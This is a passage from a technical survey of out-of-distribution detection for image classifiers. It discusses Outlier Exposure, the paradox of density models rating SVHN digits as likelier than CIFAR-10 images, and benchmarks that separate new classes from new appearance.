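Tack and colleagues used a proper resizing method to build replacements, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), with 10,000 images each. They also left out classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as "airliner" and "ambulance". But the flawed sets stayed in use. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2021) still included them in a comparison of detectors. Zhang and colleagues dropped them from their benchmark and criticised the pytorch-ood library for keeping them.

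Traces of resizing can reveal which dataset an image came from, even in modern web collections. In *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026), researchers shrank images to 224×224 pixels, enlarged them to their original size and subtracted the originals. A network trained to identify the source collection from the resulting differences was right 88.46% of the time, against 84.21% with the normal images. These differences also depend on each image's original size and fine detail, so faulty processing need not be the cause. Still, the result shows that cleaner resizing alone may not make two collections look alike.

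Zhang and colleagues later corrected both the tuning and the test images. They chose ODIN's settings on separate validation images from classes absent from the tests, and its AUROC on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 was 82.9%, below the 88.0% of plain MSP. Because they used a ResNet-18 and different test sets, the reversal can't be attributed to the change in tuning alone. ODIN still beat MSP on far-OOD images for an ImageNet classifier, by 89.5% to 85.2%.

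### Training on outliers

MSP and ODIN both use a classifier trained only on images from its own classes. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced Outlier Exposure, which also trains the classifier on a large and varied collection of other images, to teach it to give no class a high probability for them. They hoped the classifier would do the same for kinds of unknown image that the collection did not contain.

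The training loss has two parts:

average of −log f_y(x) over labelled training images + λ × average of H(U; f(x′)) over outliers.

Here f_y(x) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The first part is the usual classification loss, which is small when this probability is high. In the second part, x′ is an outlier, U is the uniform distribution, which gives all k classes the same probability, and H is the cross-entropy:

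H(U; f(x′)) = −(1/k) × (log f₁(x′) + … + log f_k(x′)).

With ten classes, the cross-entropy is lowest, at 2.30, when every class receives 10%. It rises to 4.52 when one class receives 94% and the other nine share the rest equally. Training therefore penalises confidence on outliers and rewards it on labelled images, and λ sets the balance between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images and applied MSP at test time as before.

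"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" started with an ordinary trained network and continued training it for ten passes through the CIFAR data, adding outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Because the CIFAR datasets came from that collection, the paper excluded every image that appears in CIFAR. The extra training used about 1% of the collection, and 50,000 outliers worked almost as well. This training barely affected accuracy on ordinary test images. The CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%.

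Hendrycks and colleagues avoided ODIN's tuning problem by choosing λ with noise and distorted training images rather than the real test sets. They distorted the images by, for example, averaging two pictures or shuffling the pieces of one. The test sets included SVHN and Places365, the two datasets that became standard unknowns for CIFAR classifiers. Earlier in 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues had considered SVHN as a possible source of training outliers.

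Lee and colleagues had used synthetic outliers, which a second network generated near the class boundaries. Hendrycks and colleagues reran that method with a single network and fixed settings for all test sets. For CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 88.1% with plain MSP, 89.6% with synthetic outliers and 97.2% after further training on real outliers. Making outliers by adding noise to training images did not help, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern.

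Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC on every set of real images, though by very different amounts. The paper also applies the method to density models and calibration.

| Unknown images | CIFAR-10 model: MSP | CIFAR-10 model: with outliers | CIFAR-100 model: MSP | CIFAR-100 model: with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.8% | 98.4% | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| Places365 | 87.8% | 96.2% | 74.2% | 86.5% |
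| LSUN | 89.1% | 97.6% | 70.7% | 83.4% |
| Textures | 88.4% | 97.7% | 73.8% | 84.8% |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 87.9% | 93.3% | 75.4% | 75.7% |

### Why CIFAR-10 images stayed hard to detect

With the extra training, the CIFAR-100 model gained between 11 and 16 points on house numbers, scenes and textures, but only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 images, where its AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6%. CIFAR-10 had been the easiest of the five datasets for this model to detect, and it became the hardest by almost eight points.

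The outliers almost certainly included dogs, ships and trucks, because Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the images that belong to CIFAR, and 80 Million Tiny Images contains many other photographs of the same things. The CIFAR-100 model did not get better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, even though it had probably trained on outliers from CIFAR-10's classes.

The selection of the CIFAR images may be part of the reason. Krizhevsky's students kept only realistic photographs with one prominent object, while the rest of Tiny Images is full of clutter and wrong search results. A network could reduce the outlier loss considerably by giving low-confidence predictions whenever an image has no clear central object. This would help it detect scenes, textures and perhaps house numbers, but not CIFAR-10 images, which passed the same selection as those in CIFAR-100.

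This can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 model did improve on CIFAR-100 images, from 87.9% to 93.3%. Its task is also easier because it has to recognise only ten broad classes, while the CIFAR-100 model must assign high confidence to pickup trucks, buses and wolves but low confidence to the trucks and dogs in CIFAR-10. The outliers probably also include pictures of the hundred known classes, which would train the network to assign low confidence to some of the things it should recognise. Liang and colleagues had found the same imbalance between the two directions with ODIN, and suggested that the lower accuracy on CIFAR-100, about 77% against 95% on CIFAR-10, might be the cause.

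Hendrycks and colleagues also tested larger images. They took a classifier already trained on Places365 and continued its training with part of the full ImageNet collection as outliers. Its AUROC rose from 66.6% to 91.4% on textures, but only from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 kinds of scene that are missing from Places365. As with the smaller images, training on outliers did little to improve detection of new classes that closely resembled a large and varied set of known ones.

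### Shared classes and a new outlier set

A class is not unknown to a network that has trained on examples of it as outliers. The CIFAR-10 model's result on CIFAR-100 is open to this objection. The network did not train on the test images, but it probably trained on other pictures of CIFAR-100 classes such as apples and mushrooms, so it may have learned to reject those classes in particular. Zhang and colleagues warn that this overlap turns the test into ordinary supervised classification, and they found such overlap in the first version of their own benchmark.

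But overlap can't account for all of the gain. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from only ten CIFAR-100 classes. Its average AUPR over the test sets was 78.5%, against 59.2% for an ordinary classifier with MSP. Using thirty classes raised it to 85.1%, and adding more made little difference. None of the CIFAR-100 classes is a house number or a texture, so some of what the network learned must have carried over to different kinds of image.

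Researchers needed another outlier set after 80 Million Tiny Images was withdrawn in 2020. Zhang and colleagues made one, TIN-597, from ImageNet. They took the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, which they use as a test set, and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes. With these outliers, a CIFAR-100 classifier averaged 88.3% near-OOD AUROC, compared with 80.3% for MSP.

That average combines CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet, which shares its source with the outliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high score to this similarity. Scores of 100% on Tiny ImageNet and 76.6% on CIFAR-10 would give the same average. On the far-OOD sets, Outlier Exposure reached 81.4%, and several methods that use no outliers did better. Keeping the test set's classes out of the outliers removes one shortcut, but images in the two sets can still look alike.

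### The cost on altered images

A classifier that has learned to be unsure about many unfamiliar images may also do worse on unusual images of classes it should recognise. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this with two sets of ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and the other with TIN-597 as outliers. They measured each classifier's accuracy on three other datasets of images from CIFAR-10's classes. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain pictures from other sources, and CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with fifteen kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and heavy compression.

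Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on these images by over 10%. It improved detection of unknown classes on most test sets, but not on MNIST, whose white digits on a black background look nothing like the outliers.

The choice of outliers may have made the loss larger. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, and so does TIN-597. A network that learns to treat the look of such photographs as a sign of an outlier will do badly on an ImageNet picture of a dog. The choice of outliers doesn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose damaged pictures come from CIFAR-10.

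Li and colleagues also report a marked fall in accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They adapted their code and training settings from Zhang and colleagues, who had found a fall of only about 0.4 points. Hendrycks and colleagues had found a fall of 0.1 points when they added outliers to an already trained network. The early papers measured accuracy only on ordinary test images, where the fall was small. For a camera that must work in fog, lower accuracy on damaged images could matter more than better detection of house numbers.

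## Density models that rate house numbers as likelier than training images

MSP, ODIN and Outlier Exposure all rely on a classifier, which learns to tell its classes apart but not which images are common. A density model learns the distribution of the training images, which requires no labels. It gives every possible image x a probability density p(x), which should be high for images like the training data and low for others. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed that a system should decline to make a prediction when this density is too low. By 2018, neural networks could model small photographs well enough to generate new ones, so researchers could test Bishop's proposal on CIFAR-10.

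Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that likelihood failed to flag SVHN digits as unfamiliar to a model trained on CIFAR-10. They used Glow, a reversible network that maps each image to a point in a space with a simple bell-shaped density. An image's log-likelihood, log p(x), is the log density at that point plus a correction for how much the mapping stretches the space around the image. They reported bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the 3,072 colour values in a 32×32 image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. SVHN digits averaged 2.39, compared with 3.46 for CIFAR-10 test images and 3.39 for the training images. Over 3,072 values, the gap between the two test sets is about 3,300 bits, which makes a typical digit's density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

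The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods was higher, so a few odd digits did not cause this. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training. Two other density models behaved the same way: PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs an image. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than digits.

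### Similar averages, smaller spread

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result with the means and variances of the pixels. In one dimension, the log density of a standard normal distribution is a constant minus x²/2, so its average over data with mean 0 and variance v is the constant minus v/2. Data drawn from the distribution itself have a variance of 1, so their average is the constant minus 0.5. Data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 have a higher average, the constant minus 0.125.

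For images, they approximated log p(x) near the mean image by its slope and curvature. The slope term cancels if the two datasets have the same mean, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. That leaves

average log p over SVHN − average log p over CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)],

where H contains the second derivatives of log p, each Σ is a covariance matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. They then simplified Glow so that its stretching correction was the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood, and the expression reduced to

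(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²).

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. This smaller variance is described in the paper as SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The α values depend on the trained weights, and σ² is the variance of the bell-shaped density. Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the network learns.

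The approximation is crude away from the mean image, and the final formula covers only the simplified Glow. But it predicts that shrinking the variance of any set of images should raise the set's likelihood, which is easy to test. Nalisnick and colleagues greyed CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving every pixel value towards the middle of its range, and the likelihood of both sets rose. A greyed photograph of a dog therefore gets a higher likelihood than the original, although it looks less like the training data.

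Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, did the opposite and added faint random noise to the digits. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from a very low value to nearly 100% once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. They start from an identity that Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem used in 2022. For known images with distribution P, unknown images with distribution Q and a model that has learned P perfectly, the average log-likelihood of the known images minus that of the unknown ones is

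KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how far Q is from P and is never negative. H, the entropy, measures how spread out a distribution is. If P is much more spread out than Q, the difference can be negative, so a better density model would not necessarily fix the problem.

### An AUROC far below 50%

The Outlier Exposure paper reported the same failure with PixelCNN++. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the model on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood to flag unknown images. The AUROC was 74.8% on Places365, 52.4% on CIFAR-100 and 15.8% on SVHN.

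An AUROC of 15.8% is much worse than guessing. In about 84 of every 100 pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one digit, the model rates the digit as likelier. The likelihood does help separate the two datasets, but in the opposite direction from the one the test assumes. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would give an AUROC of 84.2% on SVHN but only 25.2% on Places365, so a user would have to know which kind of unknown image to expect before choosing which to flag. On CIFAR-100, neither choice is much better than chance.

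Training on outliers helped here too. Hendrycks and colleagues penalized the model unless a CIFAR-10 image's likelihood exceeded an outlier's by a set margin. This raised the AUROC to 89.3% on Places365, 68.5% on CIFAR-100 and 75.8% on SVHN. The CIFAR-100 and SVHN figures are still well below those for plain MSP with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Correcting the likelihood

Most repairs keep the density model but compute a different score from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. A bell-shaped density in 3,072 dimensions is highest at its centre, yet almost all samples from it lie about 55 standard deviations away, because there is so little space near the centre. An image can therefore have a high density and still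 be unlike anything the model would generate. The test detected several of the datasets that the plain likelihood had missed. It can't help when unknown images have the same likelihoods as known ones, and the 52.4% on CIFAR-100 suggests that this is nearly the case there.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared two density models. They treat an image as a background part plus a semantic part, and argue that the background dominates the likelihood. Their second model has the same design as the first but trains on images in which they have replaced randomly chosen pixel values. This damages the objects while leaving much of the general statistics intact. The score is

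log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the second model's density. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 9.5% to 93.1%.

Ren and colleagues chose the settings for this test using greyscale CIFAR-10 images as stand-ins for unknown inputs. Those images show the ten known classes, so this favoured settings that detect a change in appearance. The paper's main experiment is closer to a test of new classes. It uses DNA fragments from bacteria, treating classes discovered before 2011 as known and those discovered after 2016 as unknown. In that experiment, the ratio raised the AUROC only from 62.6% to 75.5%.

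Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, traced the problem to how simple an image is. They took images of pure noise, averaged them over larger and larger blocks, and found that the likelihood rose steadily as the images became plainer. They then measured complexity by the size of an image file after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the likelihood was below −0.9. Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the model's own code length, both in bits per dimension:

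S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

The density model and the compressor both give a house-number image a short code, so the corrected score no longer rates the image as unusually familiar. The table gives the AUROC before and after the correction.

| Compared with CIFAR-10 training images | Glow: likelihood | Glow: corrected | PixelCNN++: likelihood | PixelCNN++: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
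| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The correction reverses the result on SVHN but does little for CIFAR-100 with PixelCNN++. Glow does better on CIFAR-100, at 73.6%, but part of that probably comes from the difference between images the model has trained on and images it has not. Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the known group, and the last row shows that Glow's corrected score partly separates these from CIFAR-10's test images, a comparison that should give 50%.

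*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) reports the highest figures. Its network estimates the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the pixels. An unfamiliar image in a small, isolated bump of density can have almost no gradient, just like a familiar one. Adding noise blurs the density, and with enough blur the gradient at such an image points towards the training data. Mahmood and colleagues therefore measure the gradient's length at ten noise levels and flag images whose ten values are unlike those of the training images. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was between 95.5% and 99.1%, depending on how they compared the values. They also tested CIFAR-10 against other datasets, including the resized Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images, which have processing artefacts, and scored close to 100% on those two. They did not test on CIFAR-100.

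### SVHN as a test set

Serrà and colleagues point out that compressed file size could replace the likelihood with almost the same results. On SVHN, where the likelihood gave 8.3%, a rule that flags images with unusually small files should therefore reach roughly 90%. That is close to MSP's 91.8% in the Outlier Exposure paper, although the rule uses no labels, neural network or information about what the image shows. A classifier could therefore score well on SVHN by responding only to how smooth the digits are. Places365 offers a partial check, because scenes tended to have lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, so the small-file rule would probably fail on them.

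SVHN's official training and test sets also differ more than a random split would, which affects density models trained on it. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, compared the two sets using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images lie in the features of an ImageNet classifier. Two random parts of the training set were 3.3 apart, but a part of the training set was 16.7 from a part of the test set. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. The SVHN test set contains a larger share of simple images, so a diffusion model trained on SVHN gave the test images a higher likelihood than the training images. Xiao and colleagues published a reshuffled version, SVHN-Remix, which removes this reversal.

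The mismatch hardly affects digit classifiers, whose loss was similar on both versions. It also doesn't undermine the comparison of CIFAR-10 with SVHN, since no model in that test is trained on SVHN. But the choice of digits could change how badly a density model fails, because simpler digits tend to get higher likelihoods.

### Why low density is not enough

Li and colleagues, whose 2025 paper also criticises detectors based on classifiers, argue that density answers a different question from the one a detector needs to answer. The probability that an image x is OOD depends on the ratio

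p(x|OOD) / p(x),

and p(x) supplies only the denominator. An image can be rare among the known images and rarer still among the unknown ones. The ratio also stays the same if someone stores the pixel values on a different scale, while the density changes.

Their example uses single numbers instead of images. Known values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and unknown values follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The density model is a bell curve with mean μ. Setting μ to 0 describes the known data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving μ towards minus infinity makes the model describe the data terribly but raises the AUROC to 92.1%. The bad model does better because it flags only large positive values, whereas the correct model also flags large negative values, which are almost certainly known.

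That rule works only because the unknown values lie to the right. If their mean were −2, the correct model would still score 85.5%, while the bad one would fall to 7.9%. Flagging low density is therefore sensible if we know nothing about the unknown data and treat every value as equally likely under it. This assumption is poor for images, because nearly all pixel arrangements look like noise, while real photographs and house numbers are far smoother. The corrections by Ren and by Serrà replace it with a rough guess at p(x|OOD), which Ren takes from a model of corrupted images and Serrà from a file compressor. This may explain why both corrections work on SVHN. It may also explain why Serrà's does so little for CIFAR-100, since a general description of images gives no reason to expect apples rather than dogs.

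Newer models still have this problem. Li and colleagues scored images by the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet. This worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) again found higher likelihoods for SVHN than for CIFAR-10. The separation improved when the comparison included only the CIFAR-10 images that a classifier labelled correctly, but a deployed detector must also accept the difficult ones.

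Kim and Yoon's method gets the ordering right by adding noise to every test image before computing its likelihood. The amount of noise depends on how much the image differs from the training images in the features of a separate, pre-trained network. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the density model only the noise. In that version, all the information about whether an image is familiar comes from the pre-trained network, and the density model only measures the amount of noise.

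## Separating new classes from new appearance, 2019 to 2021

A high score on SVHN may reflect only how smooth the digits are. From 2019, researchers built tests in which the classes change but the images look much the same. They also searched the existing test sets for pictures of known classes.

### Withholding one class at a time

In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville argued in 2019 that testing one dataset against another rewards detectors for picking up irrelevant differences. Datasets differ in camera, compression and how people chose the pictures. A classifier should cope with these differences, and a detector should flag an image only when the object itself is new. They warned that apparent progress on the benchmarks might only reflect better recognition of each dataset's quirks.

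The task determines which differences are relevant. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes. For a program that classifies objects, it is still a bed, and Ahmed and Courville consider it a bias if the kitchen lowers the program's confidence.

Their evidence was the simple model of pixel values, which detected shrunken LSUN scenes almost perfectly but did little better than chance on classes withheld from CIFAR-10. Its average precision was 96.84% on Tiny ImageNet patches, 99.03% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures and 99.21% on iSUN, another set of scenes. Chance is about 50% in these dataset tests if both groups are equally large, compared with 10% for a withheld class, but the model still scored far above chance on four of the five sets. Faulty resizing probably helped it on the shrunken pictures. The five sets didn't include SVHN or Places365,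 so the result doesn't show that every pair of datasets is this easy to separate.

Ahmed and Courville recommended withholding classes instead. They trained networks on nine CIFAR-10 classes and tested whether images of the tenth received low confidence. They withheld each class in turn, because a single fixed split could favour a detector that exploits a quirk of the withheld class, and trained three networks for each split. The networks labelled 96% of the images from known classes correctly, but the average precision of MSP was only 34.9%. ODIN, with the same settings throughout, reached 36.6%.

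The choice of withheld class made a large difference. MSP scored 49.1% with deer withheld and 14.1% with automobiles withheld, perhaps because a network that has learned "truck" but not "automobile" confidently labels many cars as trucks.

Ahmed and Courville also wanted a test closer to practical use, such as in software that should pass a photograph of an undescribed species to an expert. They took five groups of similar classes from ImageNet and again withheld one class at a time. The table gives average precision and the chance level for each group.

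| Group | Classes | Chance | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

When the withheld class was the ambulance, MSP scored 11.1% and ODIN 9.5%, about the same as random guessing. The low scores may be partly due to the classifiers, which had only about 1,300 training images per class. They labelled 88% of known fungi correctly but only 68% of known spiders, and if a classifier gives known spiders low confidence, low confidence can't be used to pick out a new one.

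Withholding classes doesn't remove every irrelevant cue. Ringneck snakes are small, so people often photograph them in their hands, and most race cars appear on race tracks. A detector could flag the hand or the track. Ahmed and Courville give this as another reason to withhold each class in turn.

They also tried to make the networks rely more on the shape of whole objects, by training them to predict both a picture's class and how far it had been rotated. This raised the CIFAR-10 average from 34.9% to 40.2%, and the result for cats from 38.1% to 53.1%. On the ImageNet groups, the gain was less than two points.

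### Photographs and sketches

Withholding classes keeps the appearance of the images steady, so it can't measure how much a change in appearance would have helped the detector. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (*Generalized ODIN*, 2020) varied class and appearance separately. They used DomainNet, which has images of the same 345 classes in several styles, including photographs and sketches. They divided the classes into halves, A and B, and trained a ResNet-34 only on photographs from A. Photographs from B have new classes in a familiar style, sketches from A have known classes in a new style, and sketches from B are new in both respects.

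The paper's main purpose was to free ODIN from tuning on unknown images. Hsu and colleagues fixed its temperature at 1,000 and chose the size of the pixel change using known images only. They also proposed a new detector, which starts from the fact that softmax probabilities assume the image belongs to one of the known classes. If d stands for that assumption,

p(y | d, x) = p(y, d | x) / p(d | x).

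An image might have a 10% chance of belonging to one of the known classes and a 9% chance of being a ship. Dividing 9% by 10% gives "ship" a probability of 90%, although the image is probably not a ship. Hsu and colleagues therefore built each logit as a quotient, h(x)/g(x), hoping that h would behave like the numerator and g like the denominator. They used the largest h as the detection score. In the version called DeConf-C, h is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and a learned vector for the class. Training includes no unknown images, so h and g are not guaranteed to behave as intended.

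The table gives the AUROC against photographs of known classes.

| Test images | New classes | New style | MSP | ODIN | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from B | Yes | No | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| Sketches from A | No | Yes | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Sketches from B | Yes | Yes | 81.8% | 85.7% | 89.1% |

New classes alone were the hardest to detect, a new style alone was easier, and the two together were easiest. The order was the same for these three detectors on infographics and quick drawings. A fourth detector, which measures distances between features, was close to chance on photographs of new classes, at 53.6%. With a threshold that accepted 95% of photographs of known classes, none of the four detected more than 15.4% of those of new classes.

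The order of difficulty is much clearer for some detectors than for others. The gap in AUROC between new classes and a new style was only 0.4 points with MSP but nearly 15 with DeConf-C. Replacing photographs of new classes with sketches of new classes raised DeConf-C's AUROC by 19.3 points, while replacing sketches of known classes with sketches of new classes raised it by only 4.6.

The two changes also have no common scale. A sketch looks very different from a photograph, whereas a faint blur would probably be harder to detect than a new class. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that new classes are always harder to detect. It does show that a detector can improve on one kind of change and get worse on the other, since both ODIN and DeConf-C beat MSP on sketches but lost to it by more than five points on photographs of new classes.

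### What this means for SVHN and CIFAR-100

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN corresponds to the sketches from B, because both the classes and the appearance change. Hsu and colleagues also tested DeConf-C on this pair, with a different network, and it raised the AUROC from MSP's 88.1% to 98.8%. A researcher who tested only on SVHN would see this gain but not the loss on photographs of new classes.

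DomainNet includes sketches of known classes, but SVHN has no equivalent, so its results can't show how much of a high score comes from the new classes and how much from the new appearance.

A change in appearance doesn't always make a test easy. Hsu and colleagues added SVHN as a difficult case because density models had failed on it. SVHN was harder for their CIFAR-10 classifier with MSP than any of the five sets of photographs they reused from the ODIN paper.

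CIFAR-100 shares CIFAR-10's image source, so a detector has to rely much more on what the pictures show than it does with SVHN. But CIFAR-100's animals and vehicles are also closer in meaning to CIFAR-10's classes than SVHN's digits are. If a detector does worse on CIFAR-100, either the similar appearance or the similar classes could be responsible. Hsu and colleagues did not report a test of one CIFAR dataset against the other in their main results, so their only clear evidence on new classes alone comes from DomainNet.

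### Known classes in Places365 and Tiny ImageNet

Some images in the outside datasets belong to classes the classifier was trained on. Ahmed and Courville pointed out that Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. The usual test counts a detector as wrong if it accepts a Tiny ImageNet dog, even when the classifier correctly labels it "dog".

In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to correct this. They first moved whole classes, such as Tiny ImageNet's Chihuahuas and golden retrievers, into the known group. Then they searched the remaining classes for individual pictures that also show a known object, such as a dog sitting in a bucket.

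| Outside dataset | Images | Show CIFAR-10 classes | Show CIFAR-100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 0 | 0 |

The counts are higher for CIFAR-100 partly because some of its classes, including forest, mountain, bridge and castle, are scenes or parts of scenes. Places365 has categories for all four, so describing it as a test of an object classifier on scenes fits CIFAR-10 better than CIFAR-100.

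Yang and colleagues report a classifier's accuracy before and after adding the relabelled images to the CIFAR-10 test set, so its accuracy on the added images can be calculated. An ordinary ResNet-18 correctly labelled about 85% of the 1,305 images from Places365 and about 72% of the 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet. Under the old labels, accepting any of these images counted as an error for a detector, even though the classifier usually labelled them correctly.

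Such errors can't have distorted the AUROC for Places365 much, because AUROC is an average over the unknown images and only 3.6% of them show CIFAR-10 classes. If a detector scored 88% on the truly unknown scenes, and 50% on the mislabelled ones because it can't distinguish them from CIFAR-10 images, its overall score would be 86.6%. With CIFAR-100, 7.5% of the scenes show known classes, so a detector that scored 80% on the truly unknown scenes would lose a little over two points.

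On Tiny ImageNet, the scores fell sharply, but relabelling explained only a small part of the drop. Yang and colleagues changed the test in steps and recorded FPR95, here with known images as the positives. They tested ODIN, the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits), and Yu and Aizawa's MCD, which trains two classifiers to disagree on outside images.

| Tiny ImageNet images | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
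|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| Validation images instead | 14.3% | 22.8% | 59.1% |
| Smoother resizing as well | 49.9% | 45.6% | 61.5% |
| Known classes relabelled as well | 55.0% | 50.6% | 68.6% |

Yang and colleagues interpret the total fall as a sign that detectors responded to low-level differences between datasets and ignored what the images show. The individual steps support the first claim. Better resizing alone raised ODIN's FPR95 by more than 35 points without changing the images' content. The switch to validation images also mattered, especially for MCD, which Yang and colleagues found overfits the outside images used in its training. Relabelling added only five to seven points and changed the AUROC by at most half a point.

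That last rise in FPR95 occurs because, after relabelling, about one known image in nine comes from Tiny ImageNet, and the classifier is less accurate on these than on CIFAR-10's own images. Accepting 95% of this more varied group requires a looser threshold, which also lets in more unknown images.

In the full benchmark of six outside datasets, the ranking of detectors depends on the measure. For CIFAR-10, plain MSP had an average AUROC of 89.3%, about the same as Outlier Exposure (88.9%) and higher than the energy score (83.8%) and ODIN (82.0%). By FPR95, MSP was worse than all three.

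The paper's own method, UDG, did best for CIFAR-10 on both measures, with an AUROC of 93.8%. It adapts Outlier Exposure to a collection of outside images that includes some known objects. During training, UDG groups all images by their features. If more than 80% of a group belongs to one known class, UDG adds the group's outside images to that class. It trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on the remaining outside images. For CIFAR-100, UDG's advantage nearly disappeared, with 79.6% against 78.2% for MSP. When CIFAR-10 supplied the unseen images, which was the closest test of new classes without new appearance, UDG scored 76.2% and MSP 78.3%.

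### Whether the cue matters

One defense of the older tests is that a house number belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, however a detector recognizes it as new. A detector that flags the digit because of its smooth background still keeps the classifier from labeling it "ship". Outside the laboratory, new objects often appear in new surroundings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes changes in an autonomous system's operating environment that cause covariate and semantic shift at once. A change in appearance alone can also justify a warning, as in the nightfall example from Wang and colleagues.

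Some detectors use appearance deliberately. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) combines features from an early layer of a ResNet-18, chosen to capture texture, with features from a late layer, chosen to capture content. A detector meant to stop as many unsuitable images as possible would lose useful information by ignoring texture.

The reply holds for images that resemble the test set. It may not hold for an unfamiliar vehicle photographed by the same camera, in the same light, as the training images, because the texture would not show that the class is new. A detector that relies on appearance may also flag blurred or foggy pictures of known classes as new, and a test on SVHN can't reveal those errors.

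In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) built tests that also include images of known classes with a changed appearance, which the detector must accept. Earlier tests had either left such images out or counted them as out-of-distribution (OOD). Counting them as OOD may be better for a system that should stop working at night, so test designers have to state whether the detector should accept or reject these images.

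Another defence of the standard tests is that they may rank models correctly even if they don't isolate new classes. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the usual pairs of datasets arbitrary, but their results partly support this defence. They trained an image generator to produce pictures that look like the training data but belong to none of its classes. Leading models did worse on these pictures than on the standard sets, but models that did well on one kind of test also tended to do well on the other.

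However, Mukhoti and colleagues selected the generated pictures by how much a group of trained classifiers disagreed about them. This favours images with uncertain classifications and may leave out new objects that all the classifiers would confidently mislabel. The DomainNet results also point the other way, because the ranking of the detection scores for the same network depended on whether the classes or the style had changed.

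### What to call the shift in SVHN

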